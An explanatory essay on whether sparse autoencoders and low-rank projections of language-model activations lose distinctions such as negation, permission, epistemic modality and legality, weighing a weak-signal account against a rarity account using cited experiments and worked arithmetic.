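# Which Safety-Relevant Distinctions Are Lost First in Compressed Representations

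## The question, the four distinctions and the two kinds of compression

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. In a large language model, these are mostly activations, which are long vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or a piece of one) at each layer. People can't read these vectors directly, so researchers often replace each one with something smaller or sparser, such as a short list of features or the vector's components along a few directions, and study that instead. Any such replacement is a bottleneck, and it usually discards some of the information. It is an open question whether the discarded information tends to include the small markers that separate an allowed act from a forbidden one, or a fact from a guess.

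Take four sentences about one action:

- You may share the file.
- You may not share the file.
- You must share the file.
- Sharing it is illegal here.

All four concern sharing and a file. Suppose a compressed description keeps only the two strongest features at the word "share" or "sharing", and these stand for file transfer and instructions about documents. The four descriptions are then the same, so someone who uses them to check whether an AI agent had permission to send the file gets the same answer every time. Such a description might still look good by ordinary standards, since it has the right subject and may account for most of the original vector, but it lacks the information the check depends on.

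### Negation, modality, permission and legality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes the logical core of negation as an operator that reverses a statement's truth value. In ordinary language, the meaning also depends on scope, the part of the sentence that "not" governs. "You cannot go" refuses permission, while "You can [not go]", with brackets marking the words that belong together, grants permission to stay away. Because the words are nearly identical, a representation could keep the cue (a "not" occurs somewhere) but lose the binding (which action or claim the "not" applies to). The entry also cites a finding that people take longer to process negative expressions than positive ones and find them harder to retain, though this is a parallel from psychology, not evidence about vectors.

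Modality covers the language of possibility and necessity. Kai von Fintel's encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* separates several kinds, two of which matter most for safety. Epistemic modality concerns what is possible or necessary given what is known, as in "She might be home". Deontic modality concerns what is permissible or obligatory given a body of law or a set of moral principles. English uses the same words for both, and with "may not" the scope of the negation also changes with the meaning. "He may not have any cake" normally means that he isn't allowed any ("not" governs "may"), while "He may not be home" means that he is possibly out ("may" governs "not"). A log entry that reads "the agent may not share the file" could therefore be a prohibition or a forecast.

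Permission is one of the deontic statuses, and logicians define these in terms of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional scheme. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not". Then:

- *p* is permissible when ¬O¬*p* (its absence is not obligatory)
- *p* is impermissible when O¬*p* (its absence is obligatory)
- *p* is omissible when ¬O*p* (it is not obligatory)

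Permission and prohibition differ by exactly one negation in this scheme, so losing permission and losing negation are not independent. The position of the negation matters as much as its presence. "You are not required to share the file" is ¬O*p*, "You are required not to share it" is O¬*p*, and a description that records only "requirement" and "not" does not distinguish a free choice from a ban. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on inferences of this kind. One of the invalid inferences it includes goes from "You are allowed not to drive a car" to "You must not drive a car".

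In real contracts, it also matters whom a rule applies to. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (2022) uses separate labels for obligation, entitlement, permission, prohibition, no obligation and no entitlement. Annotators assign them relative to a party, so one clause can impose an obligation on the landlord but not on the tenant. Counting cue words would misclassify a clause that begins "In no event shall Tenant have an obligation", because it contains "shall" and "obligation" but belongs under "no obligation".

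Legality differs from the other distinctions because the wording of a sentence often doesn't settle it. An act is legal or illegal relative to the law of some place at some time, given the facts of the case. A permission, by contrast, can come from a parent, an employer or a system administrator, and may cover something that the law forbids. *Priority modality* (Kaufmann, 2026) sets out the standard linguistic treatment, due to Angelika Kratzer, in which a modal word depends on two things that the context supplies: a set of relevant facts, and an ordering that ranks the possible outcomes by how well they meet some body of rules. Changing either can make a true sentence false. Kaufmann uses tobacco laws as one example. A Dutch provision forbids sales to people under 16, while an older Massachusetts text imposes a fine on anyone who sells a cigarette to a person under 18, so selling a cigarette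 to a 17-year-old is lawful under the first and punishable under the second. The current Massachusetts text bans sales to anyone under 21, so whether a sale to a 19-year-old there is legal also depends on the date. The older text has no word for "forbidden", so a reader has to infer the ban from the fine.

"Sharing it is illegal here" is an easy case because it states the legal status explicitly. In the harder and probably more common case, the model has to infer the legal status from the place and the facts. If it doesn't, the activation never represents the legal status, so a bottleneck can't destroy it.

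### Minimal pairs and probes

To find out what a bottleneck does to one distinction, an experimenter needs sentences that differ in that distinction and in nothing else. These are minimal pairs. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) gives the reasoning for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences: when the two members barely differ on the surface, any difference in the model's preference points to the rule under test. For the four distinctions, suitable pairs might look like this:

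| Distinction | One member | The other member |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | You will share the file. | You will not share the file. |
| Permission | You may share the file. | You may not share the file. |
| Epistemic modality | She shared the file. | She may have shared the file. |
| Legality, stated | Selling to her is legal here. | Selling to her is illegal here. |
| Legality, inferred | She is 22. He sold her cigarettes. | She is 17. He sold her cigarettes. |

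The permission pair is also a negation pair. Testing the two distinctions separately would require adding pairs such as "allowed" and "forbidden", which don't use "not". In the last row, the second sentence is the same in both members, and only an earlier fact and an unstated law distinguish them.

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) turn such pairs into vectors. They wrote 350 pairs in each of four languages, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". They recorded the activation at the first token of the verb and at the last token of the sentence, usually the full stop. They then subtracted the affirmative activation from the negative one and averaged over 150 pairs to get a negation direction. A difference at the word "not" itself may reflect only the presence of that word, but a difference at "finish"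 means that information about the negation has reached the verb, which is closer to evidence of binding.

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, trained to predict one property from activations. A linear probe consists of a weight vector **w** and a constant. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering models, trains probes in the usual way. It converts the product **w**·**x** for an activation **x** into a probability between 0 and 1, and chooses the **w** whose probabilities best match the true labels. This **w** is a direction, and **w**·**x** measures how far an activation lies along it.

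A probe can read a property easily even when that property makes up a small part of the activation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two known quantities through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both quantities almost perfectly, although they accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in the network's output. The real models in the paper were vision models, but the same caution applies here. A bottleneck that keeps the large parts of an activation might drop a property that a probe could read easily before compression.

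### Sparse codes and low-rank projections

Two kinds of bottleneck account for most of the relevant experiments. The first is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use, the reconstruction **x̂** of an activation **x** is

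**x̂** = **b** + f₁(**x**)**d₁** + f₂(**x**)**d₂** + … + f_F(**x**)**d_F**

Each **dᵢ** is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(**x**) is that feature's strength on this token (zero or positive), and **b** is a fixed bias vector. Training minimises the squared distance between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty drives most strengths to zero. Some other SAEs instead keep only the *k* strongest features on each token.

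Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three such dictionaries on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the reconstruction error, **e** = **x** − **x̂**, could account for up to 35%.

Researchers usually summarise that error in one number. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists the common choices as the average squared error and the damage to the model's predictions when **x̂** replaces **x** inside the network. An average over all text reveals little about any one distinction, since a negation that affects few tokens could vanish without changing the average much. The average is a poor guide even to general behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared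 six SAEs at the same place in the model Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. The unexplained variance had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly feature effects predicted the model's behaviour.

The second bottleneck is the low-rank projection. It keeps an activation's components along *k* chosen directions and deletes the rest:

**x̂** = **m** + **VV**ᵀ(**x** − **m**)

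Here **m** is the average activation, and the columns of **V** are *k* perpendicular unit vectors, often the top principal components, along which activations vary most. The projection preserves the difference between "may share" and "may not share" if that difference lies entirely within the span of these vectors, and removes it if it is perpendicular to all of them. A projection keeps and drops the same directions for every token, whereas an SAE selects a few features for each token, so it could keep a negation in one sentence and drop it in the next.

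The two kinds of compression can also be applied in sequence, and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) measured how much performance each step loses. The method splits an activation into a "live" component, which it passes to the SAE, and a "quiet" component, which it drops. Dropping the quiet component alone preserved 92–95% of the model's predictive performance, and adding the SAE lowered that to 89–94%, so most of the loss came from the projection that removes the quiet component. Yet on probing tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the live component did about as well as the full activation at one layer and slightly better at another, so these probes did not need the quiet component.

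### What "lost" can mean

A distinction is strictly lost when no method could recover it from the compressed vector. This happens when the two compressed vectors are equal. A projection makes them equal if the original activations differ only along deleted directions, and an SAE does so if both activations switch on the same features at the same strengths. When the compressed vectors differ, strict loss is hard to establish, because a failed probe rules out only the kind of readout that the probe can learn.

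It can also happen that the information survives and no single feature displays it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains a neat proof of this possibility. Let the activation be *a***v**, some amount *a* of one direction **v**, and think of **v** as negation. Build two features that lean away from **v** on opposite sides:

**d₊** = cos θ **v** + sin θ **u**  and  **d₋** = cos θ **v** − sin θ **u**

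where **u** is an unrelated direction at right angles to **v**. Add the two in equal strength and the **u** parts cancel, which leaves a perfect copy of *a***v**. With θ at 80 degrees, each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with **v**, so a person who inspected either one would see mostly **u**. A second SAE could use another direction in place of **u** and reconstruct equally well with almost entirely different features. The proof shows that infinitely many such SAEs exist; it doesn't show that training tends to find them. But experiments on synthetic data in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) point the same way: SAEs generally failed to recover the true underlying features in full unless those features were extremely sparse. So the lack of a "not allowed" feature in a dictionary is weak evidence that the reconstruction lacks the prohibition.

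A model can also fail to use a distinction that remains in its activations, even without a bottleneck. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), attention in a model's middle layers builds a representation of the negated concept and, more weakly, suppresses the answer that the affirmative sentence would call for. If either process falls short, the model may answer as though the "not" were absent while a probe still detects it. Wrong answers alone can't show whether the distinction was lost or unused. Ozeki and colleagues found that, even without compression, the best models they tested were often inconsistent about elementary steps such as "obligatory, therefore permitted". Any claim that compression broke a model's grasp of permission needs the uncompressed model's score for comparison.

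### The retention ratio

One simple way to put a number on survival is a retention ratio. Train a probe on the original activations, keep its direction **w**, and measure how far apart the members of each minimal pair lie along **w** before and after the bottleneck:

retention ratio = mean of **w**·(**x̂₊** − **x̂₋**) ÷ mean of **w**·(**x₊** − **x₋**)

The plus and minus signs mark the two members of a pair. Suppose "may share" and "may not share" lie 4.0 units apart on average in the original activations and 1.0 unit apart in the reconstructions. The ratio is 1.0 ÷ 4.0 = 0.25. Because an activation equals its reconstruction plus its error, the other 3.0 units lie in the reconstruction error. The ratio exceeds 1 if the bottleneck exaggerates the difference and is negative if the bottleneck reverses it.

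How well the remaining separation distinguishes the groups depends on how widely the scores scatter, so a ratio of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the sentences come out right. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0, a cut-off halfway between the groups sorts about 98% of the originals correctly and about 69% of the reconstructions. If the scatter also shrank to a quarter, the reconstructions would be as easy to sort as the originals. An average can also hide uneven damage. A bottleneck that leaves half the pairs 2.0 units apart and merges the other half also scores 0.25.

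The old probe can also miss a distinction that has moved to a new direction, so a second probe must be trained on the reconstructions. Suppose the original pairs differ by 4 units along one axis and 0 along a second, while the reconstructed pairs differ by 1 and 3. The old probe measures only the first axis and gives a ratio of 0.25. But most of the distinction has moved to the second axis, and a new probe fitted to the reconstructions finds the pairs about 3.2 units apart. If both probes fail on sentences kept out of training, the distinction is no longer linearly detectable. If only the new probe succeeds, that rules out strict loss, but the model's later layers were trained on the original directions and may not be able to use the signal in its new place.

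### The missing comparison

The obvious experiment would pass matched sentences covering all four distinctions through one bottleneck in one model, tighten the bottleneck step by step, and record which ratio falls first. Repeated searches up to early December 2026 found no study that does this, though several come close.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, ask almost the same question about model weights. They compressed models by pruning (removing weights) and quantization (storing weights with less precision), and found that within a model, short-answer abilities failed in nearly the same order under both, with a correlation of 0.875. This makes it reasonable to look for a stable order of loss, but their order ranks tasks and facts after damage to the weights and has no direct bearing on compressed activations.

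*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) counted how many dimensions of an embedding, a vector that represents a piece of text, a classifier needs to reach 95% of its full accuracy. Negation took 26 dimensions, and a related property that the study labels polarity took 6. Such different counts for closely related properties suggest that results for one kind of opposition may not transfer to another, and neither count concerns permission or legality. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covered 145 English and Chinese linguistic phenomena, with 50 minimally edited sentence pairs for each, and looked for SAE features that switch on and off with each phenomenon. This method tests whether a readable feature exists, but not how much of the distinction the reconstruction loses. Ozeki and colleagues compare deontic and epistemic reasoning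 on matched patterns, but they measure only answers, not representations. Any ranking of the four distinctions therefore has to draw on experiments that differ in model, layer and bottleneck, and for legality in particular it rests more on inference than on measurement.

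## Weak signals or rare ones: two accounts of what compression drops

No study compares the four distinctions directly, but we can work out what a bottleneck should drop. SAEs and projections onto principal components are both fitted to keep the squared error between an activation and its reconstruction small, and this shared goal supports two rival expectations. On the weak-signal account, small words that reverse a sentence's meaning are lost first, because they barely change the activation. On the rarity account, whatever is rare is lost first, regardless of its meaning, so a word as common as "not" is fairly safe.

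### What a dropped feature costs

Suppose that an activation is exactly a sum of features, each with a direction **dᵢ** of length 1 and a strength aᵢ that is zero on most tokens. Now let a bottleneck reproduce everything except feature *i*. On a token where that feature is active, the error is aᵢ**dᵢ**, with squared length aᵢ². On every other token the omission costs nothing. If the feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, always with strength *m*, the expected squared error rises by

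p·m² + (1 − p)·0 = p·m²

If the strength varies, m² stands for the average squared strength on the tokens where the feature is active.

The squared errors from dropping several features simply add up only if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. When features of strengths 3 and 10 are dropped on the same token, the squared error is 3² + 10² + 2·3·10·cos θ, where θ is the angle between their directions. This is 109 at right angles and 115 if cos θ is 0.1. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so some overlap is unavoidable and p·m² is an approximation.

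Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, apply the same calculation to a whole dictionary. They assume that features occupy perpendicular directions and that each dictionary entry serves one feature. The expected loss is then the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ) over all features, where pᵢ is the probability that feature *i* occurs, nᵢ is the number of entries that serve it, and Lᵢ is the loss on it when it occurs. In their simplest case, every feature has strength 1 and needs one entry, so the best dictionary with N entries covers the N most frequent features. If features differ in strength m, the best dictionary covers those with the highest p·m².

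A sparsity penalty makes weak features more likely to be dropped. Suppose the penalty is λ times a feature's strength *z* in the reconstruction, and the feature's original strength is *m*. For a single feature with m ≥ λ/2, the loss (m − z)² + λz is smallest at z = m − λ/2, and representing the feature reduces the loss by (m − λ/2)². With λ = 2, representing a feature of strength 3 reduces the loss by 4 per occurrence instead of 9, while representing a feature of strength 1 doesn't reduce it at all, however common the feature is.

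An SAE that keeps only the *k* strongest features on each token can lose a feature at two stages. The feature may never get a dictionary entry because other features reduce the total error more, which depends on p·m² (frequency times squared magnitude). Or it may have an entry but be dropped on a particular token because *k* other features are stronger there. Frequency doesn't affect this second stage, since leaving out an active feature adds m² to the error on that token however rare the feature is.

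### The case for weak signals

A low-rank projection is the simplest example of the weak-signal account. Suppose activations vary along four perpendicular directions, with variances of 60, 30, 8 and 2. Keeping the top three preserves 98% of the variance and erases the fourth. Suppose half the sentences in the sample contain "not", and this alone accounts for the variation along the fourth direction. Two equal groups that lie a distance *d* apart have a variance of d²/4, so the two kinds of sentence lie about 2.8 units apart. The projection maps both members of each minimal pair to the same point, so the retention ratio is 0.

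Frequency matters here too. In ordinary text, where "not" might be active on 1% of tokens, the same difference of 2.8 units contributes a variance of p(1 − p)m², or about 0.08, instead of the 2 it contributes in minimal pairs. Principal components fitted to minimal pairs are therefore much more likely to capture negation than components fitted to web pages. Negation also has to rank much higher to survive a projection, since it must lie mostly within the top 32 directions if the projection keeps 32, but only has to be among the top 16,000 features to get an entry in an SAE of that size. On this arithmetic, the weak-signal account is much more plausible for low-rank projections than for large dictionaries.

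Nobody appears to have argued for the account in this form, so it is a reconstruction from arguments about related systems. Kuan and Lee (2026) come closest in *The Sound of Absence*, where they describe negation as a "weak perturbation" in models that place sound clips and captions in one shared space. They compared captions of the form "P, with Y" and "P, with no Y" on 1,000 controlled items, averaging over five versions of LAION-CLAP. Adding the negation moved the caption's embedding only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds did. On a similarity scale where 0 is an unrelated caption and 1 is a paraphrase, the affirmative caption scored 1.07 against its own negation. The models also poorly represented which sound the "no" applied to, since versions of a caption that negated different sounds had more similar embeddings than versions that mentioned different sounds.

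The effect on behaviour was large. Kuan and Lee tested eight models on one dataset of four-option questions. When the right answer was a caption saying that a sound was absent, the models chose it between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Scores that far below chance mean that the models consistently took the mention of a sound as a sign that it was present.

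One example sentence in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) illustrates the same point for text. It states that additional funding "may be available" for a programme of grants. In the SONAR sentence encoder, changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the vector less than changing the emphasis did. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.28 and 0.20.

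None of this involves a bottleneck, however, and embeddings may be a poor guide to the activations inside a language model. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that similarity between text embeddings is usually defined mainly by topic. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic, so a model trained to match topics is likely to place them close together. A language model learns to predict the next word, which often depends on whether the horse is white. Minimal pairs like those of Nguyen and colleagues could be used to estimate *m* for negation directly in a language model and compare it with the strengths of the other features on the same tokens.

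Negation isn't always faint, even in embeddings. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the difference between "not X" and "X" in the text encoder of a vision-language model. The difference was 31% as long as a typical embedding and pointed in similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. That average implies that a single shared direction would capture roughly 62% of the squared length of these differences, so one dictionary entry could represent most of the negation signal. But 31% of the length is about 10% of the squared length, so a reconstruction could omit the entire difference and still account for about 90% of the embedding's squared length.

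The weak-signal account also has to explain why a model would represent something important so faintly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests that difficulty is one reason. In one experiment, a network learned to output an easy feature, which copied one input, and a hard feature, which indicated whether the number of ones among four inputs was odd or even. By the end of training it computed both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature took up substantially more of the variance in its last hidden layer. A feature can therefore take up less variance because it is harder to compute, even if the network computes it equally well. Negation resembles the hard feature because each extra "not" flips the result, so the same bias might affect negation in language models, but this is a guess.

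### The case for rare signals

Some invented numbers show how frequency can outweigh strength:

| Invented feature | Share of tokens, p | Strength, m | Expected cost of dropping it, p·m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.01 | 3 | 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 |
| A topic | 0.001 | 12 | 0.001 × 144 = 0.144 |
| A specific authorisation | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001 |

Suppose the dictionary has room only for features worth at least 0.01. Negation gets an entry although it is the weakest of the three. The authorisation is more than three times as strong as negation but doesn't get one, and it would have to occur 90 times as often as it does to be worth as much.

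The competition for slots reverses that order. On a token where 64 other features have strengths above 3, an SAE with 64 slots drops the invented "not". The invented authorisation, with a strength of 10, would have a much better chance of a slot if it had an entry, but training may not give it one.

Chris Olah gave a version of the rarity account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A dictionary with 13 million working features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah estimated at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which implies at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Without a breakthrough, Olah wrote, it may be "effectively impossible for us to resolve features rarer than some level". Olah compared these rare features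 to dark matter and added that they are less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable for explaining average behaviour but not for a safety check, because a particular authorisation may come up once in a deployment and decide whether the action that follows is acceptable.

The evidence for this comes from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the team's largest dictionary. For 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), the team compared how often the concept's name occurred in the training text with whether the dictionaries had a feature for it. A concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency reached a little under 1 divided by the number of live features, which are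 those that switched on at least once in a large sample. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was about one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

By that rule, the invented "not" needs a dictionary of only about a hundred live features, and the invented authorisation needs about 100,000. A small research SAE with 16,000 features would therefore have no feature for the authorisation, but any of the three Claude dictionaries probably would. Real authorisations can be much more specific, though. "The user has let this agent send this file to this client" may never occur in the training text. The rule also comes from names of things, and nobody has shown that it applies to grammatical or legal distinctions. Templeton and colleagues were unsure whether frequency in the model's training data or in the SAE's matters, because the two datasets were very similar.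 If it is frequency in the SAE's data, the choice of that data affects which permissions a dictionary can represent.

A concept without its own entry may still be represented by a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. An authorisation might survive in the same way, through features for authorisation, files and clients, but such a combination is weakest on binding. Suppose the features record only which people and actions a sentence mentions. Then "Dana authorised Lee to send the file" and "Lee authorised Dana to send the file" activate the same features, and the description no longer shows who had the authority.

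An SAE could also miss rare features because common ones take up many of its entries. Michaud and colleagues consider features that vary along a curve or surface, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its error on such a feature by using more entries, each covering a smaller part of the curve. In a simulation where the most frequent feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million entries found only about 3 million distinct features. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. When the curves also varied in distance from the origin, which may be more realistic, extra entries soon stopped reducing the error and the problem disappeared.

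### Tests with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the true features of a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, spread 3,200 features over 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, so both settings matched the data.

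In one version every feature was equally common. Three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no true features. One of these, BatchTopK, had a close match in its dictionary for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Neither account explains this result, because the features did not differ in frequency or in typical strength. The authors suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it sets a strict limit on each token, whereas BatchTopK, for example, sets its limit over a whole batch.

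The other version gave the features very unequal frequencies, from about 1 token in 16 to about 1 in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE can miss most of the features with very little effect on the measure it trains on, because rare features contribute so little to the total p·m². With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of that total, and the rarest 57% for less than 2%.

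This is good evidence that SAEs favour frequent features, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two accounts. Korznikov and colleagues drew the strengths of all features from the same narrow distribution, so only frequency could separate them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has a similar limitation. It builds activations from 16,384 features whose base frequencies differ by a factor of 800, while their average strengths range only from 5.0 down to 4.0. Neither design includes a negation-like feature that is common but several times weaker than its neighbours. Adding one would be easy and would test the weak-signal account more directly than anything now available.

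Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 entries because, they argue, real dictionaries always have fewer entries than the model has features. At least three-quarters of the true features then have no entry of their own. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but had poor explained variance. Another type, which selects its features one at a time, reconstructed well by using accidental overlaps between features, without learning the true ones. Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction score could therefore lead to a worse dictionary.

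Part of the bias towards frequent features comes from the training method and may be fixable. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent learns a rare feature slowly because the feature is active in few training examples, so it gets few corrections. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates so that rare and common features learn at the same rate near a solution. On artificial data, it detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, after about 6 million training tokens, it matched a set of published SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens at picking out concepts with single features. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 entries, while the other methods largely levelled off.

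However, faster learning does not add entries to the dictionary. If the dictionary has fewer entries than the model has features, some features must be left out, and minimising squared error still favours keeping those with a high p·m². A better training method helps with the invented authorisation only if the dictionary is large enough to include it.

### Crowded tokens

Massive activations are a counterexample to the idea that rarity alone determines what compression drops. They are extremely large values that occur in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they occur mainly at the first position. They can be almost independent of the text, and they attract attention from other tokens. Suppose one is active on 1% of tokens with a strength of 300. Its p·m² is 900, which is 10,000 times that of "not" in the invented example, although both are equally common.

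*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of the models tested, massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 slots on features that point at least slightly towards that direction. That left about one slot for almost everything else about those tokens, so if a model stored a prohibition at such a token, there would be very strong competition for the slot needed to represent it.

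The usual score conceals the damage. If the first component holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total ÷ (1 − w₁)

When w₁ is 0.999, an error of 0.04% of the total variance amounts to 40% of the variance outside the first component. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B came close to this, explaining 99.96% of the total variance but leaving 33% of that remaining variance unexplained. The 33% is the relevant error for any distinction perpendicular to the first component.

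The paper also tests a remedy, which is to remove the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, which still leaves about 22% unexplained, and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models. The problem is much smaller in three published collections of SAEs (Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2). There, the error outside the first component was typically only 2–5% higher than the reported error, in part because some of these SAEs normalise each activation first. Someone who wants to know whether a given SAE keeps negation should first check the ratio of these two errors, because it takes little work to measure and can differ by a factor of hundreds between SAEs.

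Crowding can distort what an SAE recovers even without extreme values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with three true features of strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The model has only two dimensions, so the second and third features share an axis and point in opposite directions. They partly cancel, which makes the activation (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The SAE in the example reads each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. It returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

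Opposites such as "allowed" and "forbidden" could plausibly share an axis in this way, though the paper doesn't discuss them. If they do, and a policy allows reading a file but forbids sharing it, a token that carries both statuses could hold only a faint trace of either. The two would cancel in the model's own activation, so a larger dictionary could not recover them. A model that handles such policies correctly must represent the two statuses separately somewhere, perhaps on different tokens or along directions that also encode the action.

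The same paper also proves an exception for extremely sparse features. If more than one is almost never active at a time, an SAE of this simple kind recovers them all. Rarity helps here but hurts in the rarity account because the two results concern different problems. Rare features are seldom active together, but representing them also does little to reduce the average error, so an SAE leaves them out when dictionary entries are scarce. The theorem assumes at least as many entries as features, so this scarcity doesn't arise. It offers little reassurance about negation, since a "not" always comes with something to negate. Real activations are also far from the extreme case, since SAEs often use dozens or hundreds of features per token to represent them.

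### What a larger dictionary leaves behind

If rarity were the whole problem, larger dictionaries should steadily solve it by adding features for rarer concepts. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested something close to this by comparing the errors of SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. It used about 247,000 activations from 300 passages run through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier for SAEs.

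Larger SAEs had smaller errors overall, but their errors were mostly largest on the same tokens as those of smaller SAEs. For a set of SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. A linear probe on the original activation also predicted the size of the error well, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variation across all the SAEs tested.

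Engels and colleagues also split each error vector into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that it contains features the SAE has yet to learn. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. New SAEs trained only on the nonlinear part reconstructed their input less well and found less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the linear part. The nonlinear part still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

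Rarity can therefore explain only some of what SAEs lose. A distinction in the shrinking part of the error should reappear in a large enough dictionary, but one in the constant part may never do so. The study didn't examine which words or meanings the errors contained, so we can't tell from it which part would include negation or permission. Measuring the retention ratio for the same minimal pairs in a series of SAEs of increasing size would show this. If the ratio climbs towards 1 as the dictionary grows, the smaller dictionaries had too few entries to include the distinction. If it levels off well below 1, adding entries won't recover the distinction.

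### Small words and rare words under the same compression

The two accounts make opposite predictions about function words, the common grammatical words such as "of", "the" and "not". *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) provides a partial test. Quemy projected the final-layer activations of GPT-2 small onto 32 principal components, which kept 99% of the variance, and had the model predict text from the result. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 29.3 to 269. In a sample passage, the model could still predict the function words but not the content words.

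Quemy then trained compressions of various sizes to preserve the model's predictions and recorded the smallest size at which each token's prediction stayed close to the original. Eight dimensions were enough for a typical token in the most frequent quarter, but even 128 were too few for a typical token in the rarest quarter. This is evidence for the rarity account, but the experiment measured whether the model could predict a word, and a safety check needs the word's effect to persist. A compressed activation might let the model predict that "not" comes next after "You may", yet the compressed activation at "share" a few words later may not record a prohibition.

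Other results from the same work support a premise of the weak-signal account. Two directions held 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer, but removing the variation along them barely affected the model's performance. Quemy also pushed activations by the same distance along different directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The eight directions with the most variance changed them by 0.12 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information), eight random directions by 0.56, and eight directions chosen for their influence on the output by 6.0. High variance was a poor predictor of a direction's influence on the output, and some of the most influential directions had little variance.

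*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and expresses a direction's importance as its variance times the sensitivity of the model's output to it. Squared error includes only the variance. By analogy, the effect of dropping a feature on the model's output would be closer to p·m²·s, where *s* is the sensitivity. If "not" has a small *m* and a large *s*, an ordinary bottleneck gives it too little weight because squared error leaves out *s*.

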